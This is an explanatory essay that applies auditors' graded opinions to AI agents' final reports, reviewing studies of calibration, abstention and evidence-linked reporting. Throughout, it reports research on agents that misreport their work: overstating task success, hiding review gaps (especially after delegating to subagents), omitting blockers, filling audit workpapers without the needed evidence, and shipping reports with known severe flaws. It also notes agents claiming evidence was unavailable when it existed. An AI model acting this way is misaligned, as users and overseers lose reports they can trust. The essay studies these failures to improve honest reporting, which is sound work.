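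The number of reviews that left a file untouched fell from 342 to 195, and agents reported 69.6 percent of the planted defects, up from 49.9 percent. Across all runs, the user received a misleading report about 31 percent of the time, down from 46 percent.

But agents became less likely to admit the gaps that remained. Working alone, they misled the user in 80.7 percent of incomplete reviews. With subagents, they did so in 93.8 percent, admitting the gaps in only 12 of 195 incomplete reviews. The increase was statistically significant for the Claude models, while the GPT models had rates above 90 percent both with and without subagents. Delegation may have left mostly small gaps, which are easier to overlook, or the lead agent may not have known what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's tests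 and risks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes the card as saying that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Reports from real programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents, which avoided the problem of artificial tasks. They took a random sample of 435 reports and compared each with the transcript of the work before it. Of these, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one *unfaithful* claim, meaning a claim about the work that the transcript contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more.

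This figure is lower than OverclaimBench's, but the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues included reports on both finished and unfinished work, and a report counted toward the figure if it had even one unsupported statement among many accurate ones. An unsupported statement may be true, but the agent had no basis for making it, much as an auditor has no basis for vouching for stock that nobody counted.

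The researchers studied what kinds of claims go wrong using a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had conceded were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but some of the page's input controls still worked the old way |
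| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as running and healthy, but the health check concerned the old one |

Most of these agents had done real work. One was updating a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user then saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent tried uploading under the branch name it expected the pull request to use, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been uploading to the main repository, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. It uploaded the work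 there, checked the pull request and found the conflicts gone.

The 225 passing tests gave good evidence about the code but none about delivery. The agent seems to have missed this gap, since it had not looked at the page that would have revealed it. An auditor would recognise the mistake of gathering plenty of evidence on one question and giving an opinion on another.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases pull the averages up. The times exclude the gaps between an agent's output and the user's next message, when users do much of their reading and checking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, against 17.90 percent in a comparison sample.

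These are also the cases that users caught. A false report that nobody questions could do far more harm, and users may struggle to notice the worst ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of agent failure, and the users rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. The researchers drew their list from Reddit posts, in which agents misreporting their own actions accounted for 10.3 percent of the 6,623 failures users described. That figure is a share of complaints and does not show how often agents misreport. One user found out only later that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it said it had changed.

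### When the evidence is not there

The agents in OverclaimBench could have read every file. Auditors face a harder problem when nobody has supplied the evidence, and *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. It gave agents the kind of work accounting firms assign to junior auditors. For each of 45 tasks, an agent received a blank *workpaper*, a spreadsheet setting out the procedures to perform, and the records of an invented manufacturing or staffing company. The records averaged 179 files per company.

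Licensed auditors designed or reviewed the marking schemes, which had about ten checks per workpaper. Eleven models attempted each task eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every check in 69.17 percent of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 65.83 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 43.61 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, 27.50 percent.

All eleven models passed more than 85 percent of the individual checks, and Opus 5.5 passed 95.84 percent, but small error rates add up over a whole workpaper. If a workpaper has ten independent checks and an agent has a 95.84 percent chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only about 65 percent of the time. When each task was attempted eight times, Opus 5.5 passed every attempt on just 44.44 percent of the tasks, so a user who has seen an agent complete a workpaper perfectly cannot assume the next attempt will be perfect too.

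Auditors then read the agents' work to see what had gone wrong. One recurring error was what Huang and colleagues call a reluctance to leave items open. When agents lacked information that a procedure required, they tended to fill in the workpaper with whatever was available instead of noting that they could not perform the procedure as designed.

For example, auditors check what happens shortly after the year-end, because a customer who goes bankrupt in January may never pay the money it owed in December. Some agents had to perform this check without records from the new year, so they used the old year's transactions instead. A supervisor who glanced at the completed workpaper might wrongly conclude that someone had looked for events after the year-end. A human auditor in that position should leave the item open and ask the client for the records.

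Agents also made the opposite mistake of reporting evidence as unavailable when they had it. One looked at a schedule of shipping cut-off dates, found that it lacked the necessary detail and stopped, even though the full shipping log contained the answer. Auditors must look elsewhere for evidence before they report a gap. An agent that readily disclosed gaps without doing this would burden its users with needless qualifications.

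This is the closest existing test of whether agents recognise a scope limitation in audit work, but it does not show how often they miss one. Huang and colleagues describe the errors without counting them, and they designed the records to include much of what the procedures required. A dedicated test would deliberately remove documents and record how often the agent left the affected items open.

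The reviewers also noticed that agents tended to write at length about how they had reached an answer and less clearly about what the evidence showed. The PCAOB tells auditors not to list their procedures in disclaimers for a related reason.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI has found that its newest models sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

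OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle but did not mention it. The result is encouraging because instructions are much easier to change than a model. But instructions do not always work. The prompts in OverclaimBench asked agents to explain the scope of their review, and most agents whose review had a gap still did not disclose it.

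Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Users can hold developers to the scores they publish. But a company that designs, runs and reports its own test is in much the same position as managers preparing their company's accounts, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent check.

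### Caveats that leave out the fatal flaw

Some agents write a section on limitations and still mislead the reader. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks based on published science. Each agent had to form a hypothesis, carry out the research, write a report and review its own work. Another AI agent then checked all 800 transcripts for failures, using categories that human experts had developed.

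In 82.5 percent of the runs, the agent found a severe flaw during its review and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent claimed that a simple model for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems had beaten a neural network by 22.4 percent. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4 percent figure at the start of the abstract.

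This agent noticed the problem and disclosed it, but in a place where a hurried reader would miss it. Similarly, the auditor of the London and General Bank gave his frank report only to the directors.

Agents omitted critical limitations in 62.2 percent of the runs. In one, an agent studied what keeps small and medium-sized companies from adopting digital technology. It built a model in which each barrier had a weight, ranked the barriers by how much their removal would help, and put a lack of skills first. Its report listed five limitations but did not mention that the agent had set the weights by hand and that the barrier with the largest weight was bound to rank first. The agent's robustness check only varied the same weights by up to 40 percent, so it could not show whether they were right.

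Fei and colleagues also fault the agent for not disclosing that it had answered a different question from the original study, which asked how accurate predictions were. That seems harsh, since they had withheld the study's results from the agent and let it choose its own method. The omission about the weights is harder to excuse, because the agent described them as assumptions justified by the literature and so had the information it needed to warn the reader.

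The percentages in this study are less certain than the individual cases. The AI judge agreed reasonably well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues did not publish its accuracy for each type of failure. They are less confident about the group of failures that includes delivering a report with a known flaw. The models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mini, are also no longer the newest.

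The study of small companies listed five limitations but omitted one about its weights. A user who relied on the number of caveats would have thought the study candid and trusted it too much. An auditor would have asked how much of the conclusion each limitation affected, and would have found that the missing one was pervasive because the whole ranking depended on the weights.

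## What would a graded report from an AI agent contain?

A long list of caveats can leave out the one that matters, so a graded report has to tie each gap to the conclusion it affects. No standard-setter has issued a format for such a report. The table only illustrates how the auditor's decision rule might apply to an agent.

| Piece | In an audit | In an agent's final report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company's accounts are fair | The statement the user wants checked, or the result the user asked for |
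| Standard | Accounting rules | The user's instructions and any agreed tests or definitions |
| Evidence obtained | Records, confirmations, counts | Files read, searches run and tests passed, with links to the transcript |
| Evidence sought and not obtained | Scope limitation | Files that would not open or tests that would not run, and what the agent tried instead |
| Materiality | What could change readers' decisions | What could change this user's next step |
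| Pervasiveness | Whether the problem affects the accounts as a whole | Whether the problem undermines the whole answer |
| Grade | One of four opinions | Clean, qualified, adverse or disclaimed |
| Reasons | The "basis" section | What is wrong or missing, how much it affects, and what would settle it |

The claim has to come from the user's request. An agent that chose its own claim could earn a clean grade by narrowing it, say, by reporting only on "the contracts in the main folder" after failing to open the rest. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues on when anyone can check a claim about an agent, such as "a person approves every external email". Someone has to set the policy, scope, relevant records and decision rule in advance. The records then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

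Some of those records should come from outside the agent, because a log that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

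A materiality threshold may be easier to set for an agent than for an auditor. An auditor has to work out what would matter to thousands of readers as a group, while an agent usually has one user and can ask. If it can't ask, it should state the threshold it assumed. The threshold doesn't have to be a sum of money. In a software task, a misspelt label may not matter at all, while a single failing test in the payment code may matter a great deal.

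### Forty contracts, four grades

Suppose a company wants to buy a smaller one that has 40 customer contracts, worth $20 million a year in total. The seller says that none of them contains a change-of-control clause, which would let the customer leave if the business changed owners. The buyer asks an agent to check this claim against the contracts.

Losing up to $1 million of revenue would not change the buyer's offer, so the materiality threshold is $1 million. Doubt about more than $5 million would make the buyer reconsider the whole purchase, so the buyer tells the agent to treat doubt about more than that as pervasive. Auditors have no fixed figure for pervasiveness, but a user might prefer to give an agent one.

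| What the agent finds | Annual value affected | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nine contracts will not open, and the other 31 have no clause | $0.6 million | Clean |
| Nine contracts will not open, and the other 31 have no clause | $3 million | Qualified (evidence missing) |
| Nine contracts will not open, and the other 31 have no clause | $11 million | Disclaimed |
| All 40 open, and three contain the clause | $2.4 million | Qualified (statement partly wrong) |
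| All 40 open, and 14 contain the clause | $12 million | Adverse |

The same nine unopened files can lead to three different grades, depending on what they are worth. A single unopened file could be enough for a disclaimer if it were the contract with an $8 million customer. If the report gave only the number of files, such as "31 of 40 reviewed", the buyer could not tell these cases apart.

Before grading, the agent should look elsewhere for missing evidence. It might find a second copy in another folder, run text recognition on a scanned page or ask the seller for a password. It should also add known and possible losses. If it finds the clause in a contract worth $0.6 million and cannot open others worth $0.7 million, neither problem is material alone, but together they put $1.3 million at risk.

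Sometimes the agent will find both a serious error and a serious gap in the evidence. Suppose contracts worth $7 million contain clauses that contradict the seller's statement, and the agent cannot open other contracts worth $6 million. The agent should give an adverse grade and list the unopened contracts in its reasons, because a disclaimer would hide its finding that the seller's statement is badly wrong.

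Even a clean report should list the small exceptions. An auditor's published report would not normally mention an error below the threshold, but a buyer might want to phone a $0.4 million customer who has the right to leave. An agent that read 31 of 40 contracts also must not write that it read all 40, regardless of what the other nine are worth.

In the case where the unopened contracts are worth $3 million, the report could be this short:

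> The grade is qualified because evidence is missing. The contracts support the seller's statement that none contains a change-of-control clause, except for the possible effects of nine contracts, worth $3 million a year, that I could not open. I read the full text of the other 31, worth $17 million a year, including their amendments. The nine files are password-protected, and a list of their customers and values is attached. The data room holds no other copies, and the seller has not answered a request for the nine passwords, which would settle the question.

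The line on evidence matters because the grade does not show how carefully the agent looked. A search for "change of control" would miss a clause about the "transfer of a majority of the supplier's shares". An agent that only searched for keywords should say so, much as an auditor states whether the assurance is limited or reasonable.

### When the agent reports on its own work

The adverse grade fits this example because the agent is checking someone else's statement, as an auditor does. But agents often report on their own work. Suppose the buyer had instead asked for a program that finds change-of-control clauses, and the agent's program missed half the clauses in a test set. The nearest equivalent to an adverse opinion would be a report that the program is finished but does not work.

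An auditor who finds an error has to leave the correction to management, while an agent can usually fix its own program and should try. An adverse grade on its own work therefore makes sense only when the agent has run out of time, permission or ideas. The user would still benefit from knowing that the program exists and that nobody should rely on it. A disclaimer would instead mean that the agent wrote the program but had no way to run it.

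The agent that called its own finding on energy forecasts "uninterpretable" would have had to give that report an adverse grade at the top.

### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues come closest to this format in their proposals for coding agents. They recommend that an agent claiming to have completed a task state which artifact or version the claim concerns, the conditions under which it checked that artifact or version, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified.

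In one of their cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for OpenCode, the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the isolated test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

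Yang and colleagues also warn against withdrawing too much. Another agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only some supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had completed. A faithful correction keeps the claim about the other six places and flags the exception, as a qualified opinion does. They do not include materiality or a grade, and they note that nobody has tested how such reports would affect readers' decisions.

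*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) connects claims to evidence with a graph. Ordinary code first copies the agent's messages, commands and results from the transcript. A language model then groups them into pieces of evidence and phases of work, and draws labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the final claim and follow the links back to the original record.

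In one test, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then noticed that the function mishandled missing locations, so it added a safeguard and another test. The final status recorded one passing run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the evidence covered.

The model that builds the graph can group records wrongly or draw a false link, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible. They present only two case studies, which do not show whether the graph helps reviewers catch more errors. They also leave marking missing support to future work, so the graph handles evidence an agent obtained better than evidence it failed to get.

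Links to evidence can also make a weak report look sound. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small, older language model write structured reports on 60 policy passages under ten conditions. In one condition, the model received technical readouts showing how another model had processed the passage, while in a control condition it received readouts from a different passage. Reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence with the right readouts and 9.65 with the wrong ones.

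Human reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 control reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model could get the substance right by reading the passage and then add irrelevant citations to its findings. A newer model might do better, but the number of citations is not a reliable sign of quality.

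Software can check some of this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, trained a model to find nine kinds of audit risk in company filings. For each finding, the model must quote an exact phrase from the filing and explain why it matters, and a program confirms that the phrase is there. Liu and Chen report that only 3 percent of the model's claims were unsupported. But they trained it to abstain whenever a filing contained no admissible evidence of risk, so an abstention could correspond to either a clean opinion, if the company was sound, or a disclaimer, if the filing revealed too little.

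AI developers also give their models general instructions about honest reporting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model that cannot follow an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining ones. OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made. It also treats quietly delivering a weaker result as a form of dishonesty. These instructions cover much of what belongs in the reasons for a grade, but neither company prescribes a set of grades.

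### What to do when a check has no answer

Researchers who build tools for checking agents and other systems have had to decide how to treat missing evidence. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) audits whether record systems follow their own rules on when two records refer to the same thing, and it uses three verdicts: pass, fail and indeterminate. An indeterminate result counts the same as no examination. Privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions often lead to such results, so a more generous rule would let a system count as compliant when nobody could examine it.

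*EIO-Agents* (2026) also never counts an unknown outcome as a pass. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) is stricter. It records an unresolved requirement as unmet and marks that evidence was missing. It accepts a claim about "all" items only if the evidence covers the whole set. Under that rule, evidence from 31 contracts could not support a statement about all 40, even if the other nine were worth almost nothing.

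The reason for a gap matters because the user's next step depends on it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a lookup that succeeded and found nothing from one that failed, and forbids an agent to turn a failed lookup into a zero or a "no". For example, an agent that searches for a clause in a scanned contract with no readable text would find nothing, whether or not the contract contains the clause.

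The same paper distinguishes between abstaining, escalating and clarifying. An agent without the passwords to the nine contracts should abstain on them. If it finds a clause that only a lawyer can interpret, it should escalate. If it doesn't know whether "contracts" includes supplier contracts, it should ask the buyer to clarify. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) makes similar distinctions in software testing, with separate labels for a blocked device, a blocked environment, an agent's failure and an uncertain check.

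Agents could use these labels as an excuse to avoid reporting bad news. *Bounded Loops* (2026) guards against this by limiting when a checker may decline to give a verdict. The checker may decline if the request is malformed or a reference file is missing, but it must reject the work if the agent hands in an empty file, because finding nothing to check is itself a result. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tells its graders to decide whenever the evidence allows, because one undecidable claim leaves the whole run without a score.

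Pass, fail and undecidable correspond roughly to the clean, adverse and disclaimed grades. The qualified grade has fewer counterparts, because most of these schemes grade one claim at a time without weighing how much an exception matters. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) comes closer. It uses five verdicts (verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted) and reserves "supported" for a final result that rests on limited evidence.

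It also has a rule for claims that depend on other claims. An intermediate claim takes the lowest verdict among its own and those of the claims it depends on:

*v*(claim) = min(*v* from its own evidence, *v* of each claim it depends on)

If an agent has not verified the figures in a table, for example, it cannot call the total verified. The rule prevents an agent from stating a conclusion more confidently than the steps behind it allow. But an unverified figure of $100 prevents the agent from calling the total verified just as one of $10 million does. An auditor would ask whether an error in the figure could change the total enough to matter.

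### Human opinions on AI systems

Some proposals use the language of auditing for a different purpose, to describe how human auditors would judge AI systems or the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of safety and security at leading AI companies.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | Rough cost |
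|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside and rely heavily on the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Repeat some of the company's tests, read internal documents and interview staff | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Monitor the company continuously with full access to its models | Several million a year |
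| 4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and records well enough to catch deliberate deception | Several million a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. Like limited and reasonable assurance, the levels show how much confidence an audit provides, not whether the company did well. The audit report would state the conclusion separately, along with the audit's scope, reasoning and recommendations.

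Two of their ideas would also suit an agent's report. Their example of a level 1 conclusion states the length of the test and the kind of access in the same sentence as the finding, so nobody can quote the finding without them. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An agent's clean grade on 40 contracts should lapse if the seller uploads an amendment the next day.

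*Building the architecture before the crash*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, argues that the four audit opinions map directly onto AI systems. Under this mapping, a system would receive at least a qualified opinion if nobody could corroborate its evaluation of itself. It would receive an adverse finding on independence if the developer's legal department had set the materiality threshold without outside review. This stretches the audit categories. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the developer's claims are false, and a threshold set by an interested party is only a good reason to distrust them.

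*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing agents in which AI may help gather evidence, but the person who signs the opinion must be named and have the authority to withhold it. The grade on an agent's final report would be much more modest, because it would cover one piece of work and might come from the agent itself.

### What one probability hides

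An agent could give the buyer a single probability instead of a grade. Suppose the buyer asks how likely it is that a random dollar of revenue is safe. The agent has read contracts worth $12 million and found no change-of-control clause. In one case, it has also read the remaining $8 million of contracts and found the clause in all of them. In another, it could not open any of the remaining contracts.

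If the agent has read everything, the answer is 0.6. If it could not open the documents for the last $8 million, it has evidence that 0.6 of the revenue is safe and no evidence about the other 0.4. But the probabilities of "safe" and "at risk" must add up to 1, so an agent that reports 0.6 for "safe" implies 0.4 for "at risk", even if it has found no clause that puts revenue at risk.

In *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory*, Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues (2022) say the most prominent problem that researchers have found with using probability for audit judgements is that it doesn't distinguish a lack of support from contrary evidence, as auditors need to do. The researchers cited in the paper recommend *belief functions*, which come from the work of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.

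A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers but can leave some of it uncommitted. *Belief* in a statement is the weight of the evidence that supports it. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, which is the weight the statement would have if all the uncommitted weight went to it.

| | Last $8 million read, all with the clause | Last $8 million unread |
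|---|---|---|
| Weight on "safe" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight on "at risk" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Uncommitted weight | 0 | 0.4 |
| Belief in "safe" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plausibility of "safe" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Grade | Adverse | Disclaimed |

The range from belief to plausibility shows how much the answer could change with further evidence. Nothing in the files will move the first figure from 0.6, while the missing passwords could move the second anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The grades put this difference into words, so the buyer can tell whether to renegotiate or to get the passwords.

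A defender of ordinary probability would assume a rate for the unread share. If about a tenth of revenue in this trade comes under such clauses, the chance that a random dollar is safe in the unread case is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96. That may be the most useful figure for a buyer who has to decide today. But the buyer can calculate it, or question the assumption, only if the agent reports the unread share separately.

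Belief functions also have problems, especially when combining evidence from several sources. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from each source, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the rule can give full weight to a cause that every source rated very unlikely. Suppose two agents investigate a crash. One puts 0.99 on the network and 0.01 on the disk, and the other puts 0.99 on the memory and 0.01 on the disk. The disk is the only cause that both allow, so the rule gives it a weight of 1. An agent can report what is supported, contradicted and unknown without using this rule.

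### How other professions grade their conclusions

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts use two scales instead of a single number. In Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, *confidence* runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, so "very likely" means at least 90 percent. The rules for US intelligence analysts forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

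With two scales, an agent could report that the seller's statement is likely true but that the agent's confidence in this judgment is low. This is more informative than "60 percent", but the buyer still would not know that nine particular contracts were the problem. The words also need definitions, because "likely" means at least 66 percent to the IPCC and 55 to 80 percent to US intelligence analysts.

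Medical guideline writers often use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They must state which of these apply, much as an auditor must explain a qualification. But the rating covers only the evidence, and reviewers can have high certainty that a drug does nothing. Readers therefore need the finding next to the rating, whereas an adverse audit opinion conveys both.

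Free-text caveats, which agents already write, are the most flexible alternative because an agent can describe a problem that fits no category, such as two contracts that seem to contradict each other. But a manager who receives 200 reports a day cannot sort them by caveat, and software cannot easily hold back the ones that need attention. An agent can also mention the worst problem in the middle of a paragraph, where it is easy to miss. A grade with written reasons makes that less likely and keeps most of the flexibility.

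Grades work less well when the evidence is complete but inconclusive. Suppose the agent can open all 40 contracts, and one worth $4 million contains an ambiguous clause that courts have interpreted both ways. No document is missing, so this is not a scope limitation. The agent should qualify its report, because the seller's flat statement that no such clause exists leaves out a material doubt. But the buyer would learn more from a lawyer's estimate that the customer has a 30 percent chance of winning in court than from the word "qualified".

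## Can a model tell when its evidence is insufficient?

To grade its own report reliably, an agent needs a signal of doubt that rises when its evidence is weak, and its grade has to follow that signal. The signal might rise when a model reads a contract clause, yet the model might still report that the clause is harmless. Or the model might qualify every report, including the sound ones, regardless of the signal. Researchers have mostly studied this with short factual questions that a model may answer or decline. They call declining *abstention*, and it resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion on a very small scale.

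### When to decline

The standard rule for when a system should decline to answer comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on errors in automatic recognition. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the rule as answering only when the system's probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining scores nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by answering, so answering is better than declining only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). If *L* is 3, the threshold is 75 percent. A model that is 60 percent likely to be right should then decline, because answering would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, while one that is 90 percent likely to be right should answer, because it would average 0.9 − 0.1 ×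 3, or 0.6 points. An auditor deciding whether to issue a going-concern warning has to weigh the possible outcomes in the same way.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Their follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, so the model should answer only if its probability of being right is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, this is equivalent to giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 converts the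 first scale to the second.

### Whether the model has a usable signal

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model assigns 70 percent confidence to each of a set of answers, about 70 percent of them are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 70 percent of its answers right and assigns 70 percent confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the mistakes.

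In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in four models, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the output probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Separately, they showed each model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

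They used another 1,000 questions to correct both measures. For stated confidence, this roughly meant replacing each level with the model's accuracy at that level. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

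| Model | Error of stated confidence | Same, after correction | Error of output probability, after correction | Discrimination of stated confidence | Discrimination of output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 26.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 15.9 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 18.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

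The correction nearly eliminated the calibration error in stated confidence, but it could not improve discrimination because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence. After correction, a user would know roughly how many of GPT-4o's answers to distrust but have little idea which ones. Grading a particular report requires knowing which answers to distrust. The output probabilities were more useful for that, though still far from reliable.

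The models' confidence affected whether they answered. When Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option for declining, GPT-4o chose it on 56.6 percent of the questions, and low confidence in the earlier round was by far the best predictor of which ones. To test whether confidence caused the choice, they measured how Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma declined 28.2 percent of the questions without this intervention, 7.0 percent with the strongest shift towards confidence, and 66.5 percent with the strongest shift towards doubt.

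This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to decline, but weaker evidence that the decision is wise. Under the strongest push towards doubt, Gemma answered only about a third of the questions and got 59.2 percent of those right. Under the strongest push towards confidence, it answered 93 percent and got 53.7 percent of those right. Declining about two-thirds of the questions instead of 7 percent raised its accuracy on the ones it answered by only 5.5 percentage points.

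### Training a model to state its doubt

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence figure with each answer. Their reward was

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

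A little algebra shows why honesty pays. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term disappears only when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, 0.27 by stating 0.9 and 0.20 by stating 1. A model that states *p* scores *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

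The second property matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Under some proper scoring rules, this strategy can still score higher than giving the best available answer, even when the reward includes a point for being right. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and states 50 percent confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty has a limit.

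They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. The model always received eight paragraphs, but one of the two it needed was missing in a third of cases, and both were missing in another third, with no indication that anything was missing. After ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, the model got 63.0 percent right, with a calibration error of 37 points and discrimination of 0.50. With the new reward, it got 62.1 percent right, with a calibration error of 3 points and discrimination of 0.69. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

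On six other sets of questions, the model's average calibration error was 21 points after training with the new reward, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before either. That is a real improvement, but a user who saw "90 percent" on an unfamiliar kind of task still could not assume the answer had a 90 percent chance of being right. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

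The method may have a deeper weakness, because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the responses a model produces during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any such training. The models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses, and even their wrong answers usually came with high confidence. Training therefore has few chances to reinforce low confidence, even where stating it would have brought a higher reward.

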